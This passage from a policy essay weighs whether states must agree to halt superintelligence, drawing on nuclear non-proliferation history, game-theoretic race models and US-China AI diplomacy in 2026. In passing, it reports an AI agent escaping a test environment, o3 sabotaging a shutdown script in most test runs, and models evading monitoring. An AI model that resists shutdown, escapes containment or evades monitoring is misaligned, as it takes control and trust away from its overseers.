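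The superpowers sometimes worked together directly. In 1977, a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test. The results were worse when the two superpowers did not cooperate. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s before withdrawing its aid, and in 1963 it showed no interest when an American envoy suggested joint action against the Chinese programme.

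| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Had tested a bomb before the treaty, and kept their weapons | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China |
| Built weapons outside the treaty | Israel, India, Pakistan |
| Joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb | North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Gave up weapons inherited from the Soviet Union | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
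| Stopped before building a weapon | West Germany, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and others |

More than thirty states have explored the nuclear option and nine have weapons today, so over twenty stopped. The superpowers were not responsible for every case, since some states only made preliminary studies and Sweden had strong opposition at home. But their joint record is far better than that of the United States alone between 1945 and 1964, when every country that made a determined attempt got the bomb.

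Joint prevention did not require the superpowers to trust each other or give up their own weapons. A worldwide halt to superintelligence would be harder because it would have to bind the leading states too, and it would last only as long as they cooperated. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation the nuclear regime has depended on.

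### Where AI differs

In some ways, AI is harder than the bomb for one state to control. A stolen AI model is ready to run, whereas Soviet engineers needed four years to build the mines, reactors and plants to make a bomb after Soviet spies obtained a description of it in 1945.

Atomic energy also had almost no commercial use in the 1940s, so withholding uranium barely affected ordinary businesses. AI is already in use throughout the economy, so a ban would take something valuable away from voters and companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states could reward members with civilian reactors because inspectors can usually distinguish a power programme from a weapons programme. With AI, the general-purpose model offered as a reward may itself be dangerous.

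The American government ran the Manhattan Project and decided what its scientists could publish, whereas private companies lead AI development. Selling their models exposes them to distillation, but it also lets other governments test what a rival has built, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. A surprise like the Soviet atomic test of 1949 is therefore more likely to come from a model that its developer has kept secret.

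A lead in AI, however, might compound, which could give the leader a better chance of stopping rivals than the United States had. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack. By 1961 the United States had 22,229 warheads, many times the Soviet total, and it still could not attack safely. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. If AI research accelerated itself, the leader might be able to locate and disable the data centres of a rival that arrived four years late, without killing anyone. Truman could not have done this to Soviet reactors. But the American lead in AI is only four to eight months, at most about a sixth of the lead that the United States had in 1945.

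## Whether an agreement among states is the only alternative

The United States could not stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb, and no state today looks able to do more than delay its AI rivals. Even so, states may not need to agree. A set of restrictions might last even if outsiders build what it restricts, or something other than a treaty might hold the outsiders back. These possibilities matter because an agreement looks hard to reach. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks binding coordination on AI may be impossible under current conditions.

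### Adapting to capabilities that spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier of AI from those that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Frontier policies, for instance ones meant to track how fast AI is advancing, can concentrate on a few enormous projects. Targeting a fixed capability gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

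Toner asks readers to imagine that a small nuclear weapon required less and less uranium over time. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She would use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when anyone can get it. Governments could use that time to help power and water companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Better forecasting and keeping the best models private for a while both lengthen the buffer. The plan still works if an outsider eventually builds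 the same system, because it aims only to gain time. Each country can do most of the preparation without anyone else's consent.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They want defences where harm occurs, such as email filters that can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. They also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make everyone vulnerable to those companies' mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) favours practical rules for each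 sector over a nuclear-style regime.

Adaptation can fail if the buffer is short. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026. Four months would have been enough time to write the Windows fix, but it might not have been enough for many hospitals to install it.

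A much larger test is now under way. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, describes it in a November lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Frontier AI systems found serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and engineers are hurrying to repair them before attackers find them. Ball expects other dangerous capabilities to follow, each with its own emergency programme, and the emergencies to overlap. Toner doubts that adaptation would prevent a catastrophe if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

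One outsider does not ruin a regime when attacks do limited damage and defenders can learn from them and adapt, as with fraud and most hacking. An engineered pandemic is a harder case, because a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software update, and a disease released in the least prepared country can spread to all the others.

Adaptation does not help much against a superintelligence that escapes human control, or against a state that uses one to dominate the rest, because there may be no second attempt to learn from. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor largely avoid the problem by expecting AI to change society over decades, with people still in control. If they are right, few regimes need to stop every outsider. The twofold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic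 is a reason not to rely on their forecast, though they could fairly reply that hospitals and factories adopt better models more slowly than laboratories release them.

### Restraint by one state

A government could stop its own companies and hope that others follow. According to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a critical opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. They say the bill would stop a global race.

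Restraint of this kind has sometimes spread without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. Neither side inspected the other. But both already wanted to be rid of the weapons, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might have lost control of its own. Restraint did not spread after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, even after it had joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

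An American halt would probably succeed only if China already wanted to halt too. If China did not, the American halt would delay AI progress by only the few months of the American lead.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a less demanding kind of self-restraint. The United States would keep developing AI but convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. That could remove an adversary's motive for attacking first, and perhaps some of its motive for racing.

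The difficulty is making the promise believable. Suppose trampling a rival is worth G to an aggressive American government, and breaking its promise costs it m. Breaking the promise then yields G − m and keeping it yields nothing, so the government keeps it only if

m ≥ G

The damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would need other countries' good opinion less. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help. The money is gone whatever the government does later, so the government compares G − m with −m, and the amount spent, m, does not affect its choice. An aggressive government would also gladly spend the money to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable.

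Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, since consequences that restrain a government today may be trivial once AI has made that government far stronger. Governments also change, so a rival that trusts the current president has to worry about the next one. It also has to worry about how overwhelming power might change either of them.

Some of the more speculative proposals are meant to make m large enough. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could also build weapons that physically cannot fire until someone else has attacked, or a switch that cuts power to its military data centres if it strikes first. All of these would take considerable technical work, and it is very hard to imagine Washington accepting any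 of them now.

The proposal is more promising if the rival is uncertain. In Patell and Guest's model, a preventive war costs the rival c, while being trampled costs it a larger amount, L. If it thinks it will be trampled with probability p, it does better to attack when

pL > c

Suppose being trampled would be ten times as bad for China as the war. Beijing would then attack if it put the probability of being trampled, p, above 10%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give one state such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would be that state, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use its dominance. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, so Beijing would attack. If American assurances reduced only the last probability to one third, p would fall to 8.3% and Beijing would wait. Modest measures might therefore be enough, such as sustained diplomacy and writing respect for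 other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow.

This would make war less likely, but it would not stop anyone from building AI. A careless developer in a third country could still build a system that nobody controlled. The strongest assurances also need help from abroad. To be sure that American AI would never be used to overpower China, Beijing would have to know that the systems it had heard about were safe and that there were no others. That might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. An American government that allowed this would be accepting much of what an arms control treaty requires, without getting any Chinese promise in return.

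### Regulation that spreads through markets

A large market's rules can change what companies do beyond its borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect, because companies often follow European Union standards everywhere to avoid the trouble of making two versions of a product. The EU required new phones to use the USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple began switching the iPhones it sold worldwide a year earlier.

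This method might work well for AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer makes one and sells it everywhere, so a European rule about how to train or test the model would also protect customers outside Europe. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

So far the evidence is mostly discouraging. Chatham House finds that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Governments that might have copied the EU's AI Act have turned to lighter rules, regional bodies, or deals with the United States and China. Europe has few frontier companies and makes few chips, which weakens its authority. It also fears an American backlash and slower growth. France and Germany had lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the largest models.

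This is better evidence about governments than about companies. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to meet the Act's requirements on transparency, safety and security. If they use the same procedures for models they sell elsewhere, the Act has influenced them without any other country adopting it. But the code is not binding, Meta refused to sign it, and Chatham House thinks it is vulnerable to political pressure. It is also hard to tell how much the companies would have done anyway.

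A more basic weakness of the method is that a company can give up the market. In 2024, Meta said it would not release some of its new models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. The EU's AI Act also exempts military AI, and its duties for general-purpose models generally depend on a developer putting the model on the European market. A government building superintelligence in secret has no European customers to lose. A company that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would probably not drop the project to protect its European sales.

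Fear of rivals also pushes states the other way, toward dropping safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says governments make it because they believe speed will bring a lasting lead and greater security. He argues that the lead will not last, because AI capabilities spread within months, and that good rules often help companies by making their obligations clear. Each country that sacrifices regulation also helps spread tools that adversaries can use against it.

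Abiri gives governments a sound reason to regulate at home without waiting for a treaty. Rules that make hospitals safer or models harder to misuse benefit the country that adopts them, whatever China does. If capabilities spread in months, deregulating to gain a lead is less attractive, but a national ban is also less useful, because a dangerous system banned in one country will soon be within reach of developers in another.

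### Limits agreed among companies

Only a few companies can build frontier models today. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. If all these companies accepted the same limits, governments might have little left to do.

Scientists have paused research before without an agreement among states. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following February. But the pause lasted only seven months, and little money was at stake. The American government's health research agency then required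 the researchers it funded to follow its own guidelines.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition is useful but that people must keep control. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Where the first limit is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

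OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of p on average (strictly, a geometric average), its perplexity is 1/p. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

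Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows.

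The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples, which use an Anthropic score that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies that obeyed the limit honestly would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

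Kaplan's objections concern measurement, and better measures could resolve them. Enforcement is the harder problem. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say in its proposal who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. It says the suspension came "at a real competitive cost". A company that keeps to a limit while others ignore it faces that disadvantage every time. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law unless a government permits it.

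The US government backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord's commitments are voluntary, but the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This may show whether American companies can keep common rules under American supervision, but not whether Chinese companies would, since none of the six is Chinese.

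Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now favours a larger role for governments. He founded the company hoping for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals would copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this still works, but that AI is now advancing too fast to rely on it. He wants American legislation that requires risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with the access of employees, limits how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and provides some control over the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

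Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A company that shares this view can slow down only as far as its lead over China allows, unless China slows down too. Voluntary limits can make American development more careful for a few months, and they can test rules that might later go into a treaty. They would last for years only if Chinese companies followed them and the Chinese government allowed it, and the arrangement would then depend on both governments.

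### Whether a state that could stop everyone would still want an agreement

Even a state that could stop every rival, which most of the evidence suggests none can, might still need agreements. Britain came close to that position in the nineteenth century, when it had by far the world's strongest navy and tried to end the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1808 and 1860 its ships seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. But a British court ruled in 1817 that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime, so Britain negotiated search treaties with one country at a time. It forced Brazil to close its trade by sending warships into its ports in 1850. It was far more careful with the United States, and many slavers flew the American flag until Washington agreed to searches in 1862. The trade to Cuba, the last large market, ended about five years later.

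The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years. Other governments' consent reduced these losses, because a government that has agreed to a ban enforces it with its own police and courts. Consent would matter even more for AI. As algorithms improve, an enforcer would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips, as in Toner's story about uranium in the soil, and a country's own police could find them far more easily than another country's bombers could.

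An enforcer would also have to survive until it was strong enough, and rivals who feared its growing power might attack first. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would win the race and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan works only if China doesn't start a preventive war in the meantime, and then either gives in or is defeated without unacceptable harm. The plan also requires the United States to want a safety regime once it has won.

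A state that became dominant could break a treaty signed beforehand as easily as any other promise. The treaty would help only if it kept that state from becoming dominant, or gave other states something they could still use against the dominant state, such as control over some of its chips.

The enforcer's own citizens might restrain it instead. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's authority over the use of force, but the existing rules have large gaps. A president can notify only eight members of Congress of a covert operation and keep the rest uninformed indefinitely by renewing the claim of extraordinary circumstances. A 2014 reform bill would have covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but an AI system that disabled foreign data centres in an afternoon would meet neither condition.

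An agreement isn't strictly necessary for a state that could secretly and easily disable any AI project. Such a state might be able to stop everyone else for a few years without their consent. Over decades, though, it would benefit from other governments' help and would have to convince them that it was obeying its own ban. Both are reasons to negotiate while it still has rivals that can make it keep its promises.

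### When states must agree

Whether the failure of prevention makes an agreement necessary depends on the harm, the length of the regime and who can build the system.

| Condition | If no one can prevent it, must states agree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks do limited damage, and defenders can prepare before the capability spreads | No | Each country can adapt by itself |
| A single attack could be catastrophic, and defences take longer to build than the capability takes to spread | Probably | Countries need a longer delay than any of them can impose alone |
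| The regime needs less time than the leading country's lead | No | National law can bind every developer that matters |
| Every capable developer needs customers in the same market | No, for products on sale | The market's regulator can set the rules, but not for secret or military projects |
| Rivals already want to hold back, or fear sabotage if they do not | Not by treaty | An unwritten understanding may be enough while each side can see what the other is doing |
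| One uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, and developers in rival states could build it before the regime ends | Yes | Companies and markets cannot bind a rival government, and adaptation comes too late |
| The same danger exists, but states cannot agree or cannot check compliance | An agreement is still necessary, but out of reach | No lasting regime of this kind will work |

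## Whether rival states have reason to agree

Even where an agreement is the only way to stop AI progress, a government won't sign one unless it expects to do better than it would by racing. That depends largely on whether it thinks the winner could stop everyone else's progress.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the score of each outcome for the country making the choice, and higher scores are better.

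| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone scores 3 here because the winner gets a useful lead but cannot keep its rival from catching up, and it might lose control of its own AI. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back pays when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least two-thirds. This game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Both countries like mutual restraint best and neither would gain by abandoning it, but a country that doubts the other enough will race in self-defence.

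Now suppose the winner expects to lock its rival out for good, perhaps by disabling its data centres, so that racing alone scores 5. Each country then does better by racing, scoring 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. Trust does not help, because a country certain that its rival would hold back could get the highest score by cheating.

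The belief that one actor can stop all the others therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even if it is false. Doubting that one actor can do this also helps by making falling behind less frightening. If a country that held back alone could expect to catch up later, holding back alone might score 1 instead of 0, and in the first game restraint would be worthwhile at a probability of one-half.

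Both governments have to see the race this way. If Washington scores racing alone at 5 and Beijing scores it at 3, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but they assume that superintelligence *would* give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think the dangers of winning outweigh that advantage. Their illustrative scores are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text and would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.) With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They infer that even inspections that are far from perfect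 could support an agreement, and that trust would grow as each side watched the other comply.

In a second, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. So it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be over 90% confident that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a coup at home. If those raised the total risk of building superintelligence to 40%, the required confidence would fall to 60%.

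An agreement could thus require anything from slight to nearly complete trust, depending on how dangerous each government thinks winning would be. The two governments have no shared estimate of that danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show how either game can arise from the same situation. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AI or a war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still wins with probability x, which is less than half. Compared with mutual restraint, accelerating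 alone improves a country's expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

at a cost of c. If g is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. It follows from these payoffs that a country in the second case should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least g/c likely to do so.

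Beliefs about prevention enter through B, the loser's prize. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.25 and c is 15.

| What the country expects for the loser | B | g | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It soon catches up | 80 | 5 | One-third |
| It stays some way behind | 60 | 10 | Two-thirds |
| The winner locks it out | 20 | 20 | No amount is enough |

The danger c is the same in all three rows. A government can believe every warning about superintelligence and still race if it also believes the winner takes nearly everything.

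In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Repetition often makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player fears later retaliation. But AGI ends this game, so a country that cheats and builds it first never faces retaliation. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint depends partly on what the countries earn before AGI arrives. If g exceeds c and both countries stick to one strategy, careful development must earn more per round than accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the extra earnings must exceed a ninth of the difference between g and c. At 50%, they must exceed the whole difference. AI companies seem to earn more by releasing better models sooner, so this condition probably fails today.

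The model treats the countries as identical, with the same information and the same view of the risks, none of which is true of the United States and China. It also applies the full cost c as soon as one country accelerates, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional racers can increase the danger. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might do better to hold back even after its rival had started. The RAND researchers say future work should relax most of these assumptions.

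### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival something for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the model, two countries accumulate discoveries. One of these discoveries will eventually produce transformative AI, but nobody knows which. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries. Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The follower gets technology without paying for research, the leader gets a guaranteed victory, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

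Sharing technology with the follower would work better than paying it to stop racing. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid in full in advance, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

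Whether both sides want the bargain depends on the size of the lead. In one worked case, where the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it, both want the bargain only if the lead is exactly two discoveries.

| Leader's lead | Follower prefers | Leader prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | To race, because it might win | The bargain | Race |
| 2 discoveries | The bargain | The bargain | Restraint by the follower |
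| 3 or more | The bargain | To race, because it will probably win anyway | Race |

This pattern appears when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If they are worth a great deal, both countries keep racing, however large the lead. Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. A little cheating might even help, by making the deal more attractive to the follower without threatening the leader.

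Nobody can convert the American lead of four to eight months into discoveries of this kind. But the model gives a reason to bargain early, because if automated research widens the lead, China may become more willing to accept a deal just as the United States loses interest in offering one.

The bargain does not stop dangerous AI, because the leader carries on until it succeeds. It also stops protecting the follower once the leader builds transformative AI, since the follower can no longer threaten to catch up. A promise to share power after the race has the same weakness. A Chinese government that expected American superintelligence to overpower it would not accept older models as compensation.

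China already gets some of these benefits through distillation, published research and rented chips, without promising anything in return. The American controls of November 2026 may reduce what it gets this way and so make an offer of access more valuable. Washington has not publicly made such an offer. It has licensed some chips and withheld others without asking China to limit its AI development.

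### Whether China is racing

American arguments for speed often assume that China is racing to build superintelligence. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If China is not making a similar effort, the United States loses its strongest reason to do so.

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but leading in AI need not mean building superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI devices and agents, including over 70% adoption by 2027. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate more on frontier models and China more on spreading AI through its economy.

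Beijing's handling of chips also suggests that it is not sprinting towards superintelligence, since a government doing so would probably buy every good chip it could get. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, and after the November summit the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China for the more powerful H200. Huawei's data centre at Horinger is also far smaller than the largest American one. But self-sufficiency in chips would be a sensible aim for a country preparing for a longer race, and outsiders might not know about a secret project.

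Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The public evidence therefore suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, with state support for AI in general, but it does not show a government crash programme.

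A government that isn't racing gives up little by agreeing not to race. But if it holds back because it doubts that superintelligence is possible or important, it also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### The case that China would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI treaties for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, and that it is behind, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down.

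Some opponents of an agreement doubt that inspectors could catch violations. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no difference that an inspector could count. They point out that Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union repeatedly violated arms control agreements. They would rather the United States deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

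In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare, 2025), McBride and Thierer also argue that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that states in general cheat when their security is at stake. Checking compliance, they say, would require access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to give. They see little hope of agreement between countries with different values, since even people within a single country cannot agree on what a "safe" or "fair" model is. They favor dialogue with other countries but think binding limits would be foolish.

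The warning about cheating is fair if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence would deter China as well as the United States. Those dangers would deter China only if its leaders believe in them, which an American president could not safely assume. A treaty without inspections would be reckless, which is a reason to demand inspections rather than refuse every treaty.

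History is more mixed than either article suggests. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's treaty violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have saved the treaty. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, so American law did not force the country to stay in a treaty that its rival was violating. With AI, though, the United States might discover a violation too late for leaving to help.

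Peaceful AI is hard to tell from military AI, which is a strong objection to a treaty covering all AI. Katzke and Futerman agree that such a treaty would probably fail. They would limit only projects to build superintelligence, which currently need the largest data centres and have no established place in the civilian economy. A limit on the size of training runs would not require countries to agree about fairness. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms or distributed training would make these projects harder to distinguish from other AI work.

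The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg recommend is also weaker than they suppose. They cite estimates that the chip chokepoints could last five to ten years, but better algorithms would make China's actual delay much shorter. Their case for this alternative also weakens their case against a treaty, because if the United States can deny China enough chips to keep it behind, it can also limit how far China would get by cheating.

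Speed also does not protect the United States from its own systems. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown. They conclude that AI is developing "a mind of its own" and that controlling its spread is therefore extremely important. If this danger is real, an American lead does not remove it, and their recommendation to go as fast as possible makes it worse. According to a note in the article, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.

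### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their Washington summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence. China confirmed the plan, and the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

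On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A channel between them would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

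It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither the Chinese state news agency's account of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks the next day mention a separate session or an exchange of testing methods.

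Bessent did announce one new result, that the two presidents had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes no joint commitment on military decisions. It says only that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding resembles a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

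| Step | What it commits the governments to | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Meeting to discuss risks and benefits | Whether the talks will produce any rules |
| Incident channel, September | Having a direct way to warn each other | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Military crisis memorandum, September | Signing a document on crisis communication | Whether it will cover AI |
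| Human control, November | By Bessent's account, keeping people involved in major military actions | What counts as a major action and how anyone would check |

None of these steps limits chips, training or model capability. Either country could build superintelligence and still comply with them, as long as a person took part in any decision to launch a major attack.

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Exchanging test results could also help the two governments form a common view of the danger, which is important in every model of the race. But a warning comes only after something has gone wrong, so neither government could rely on warnings to learn about a secret project that is going well.

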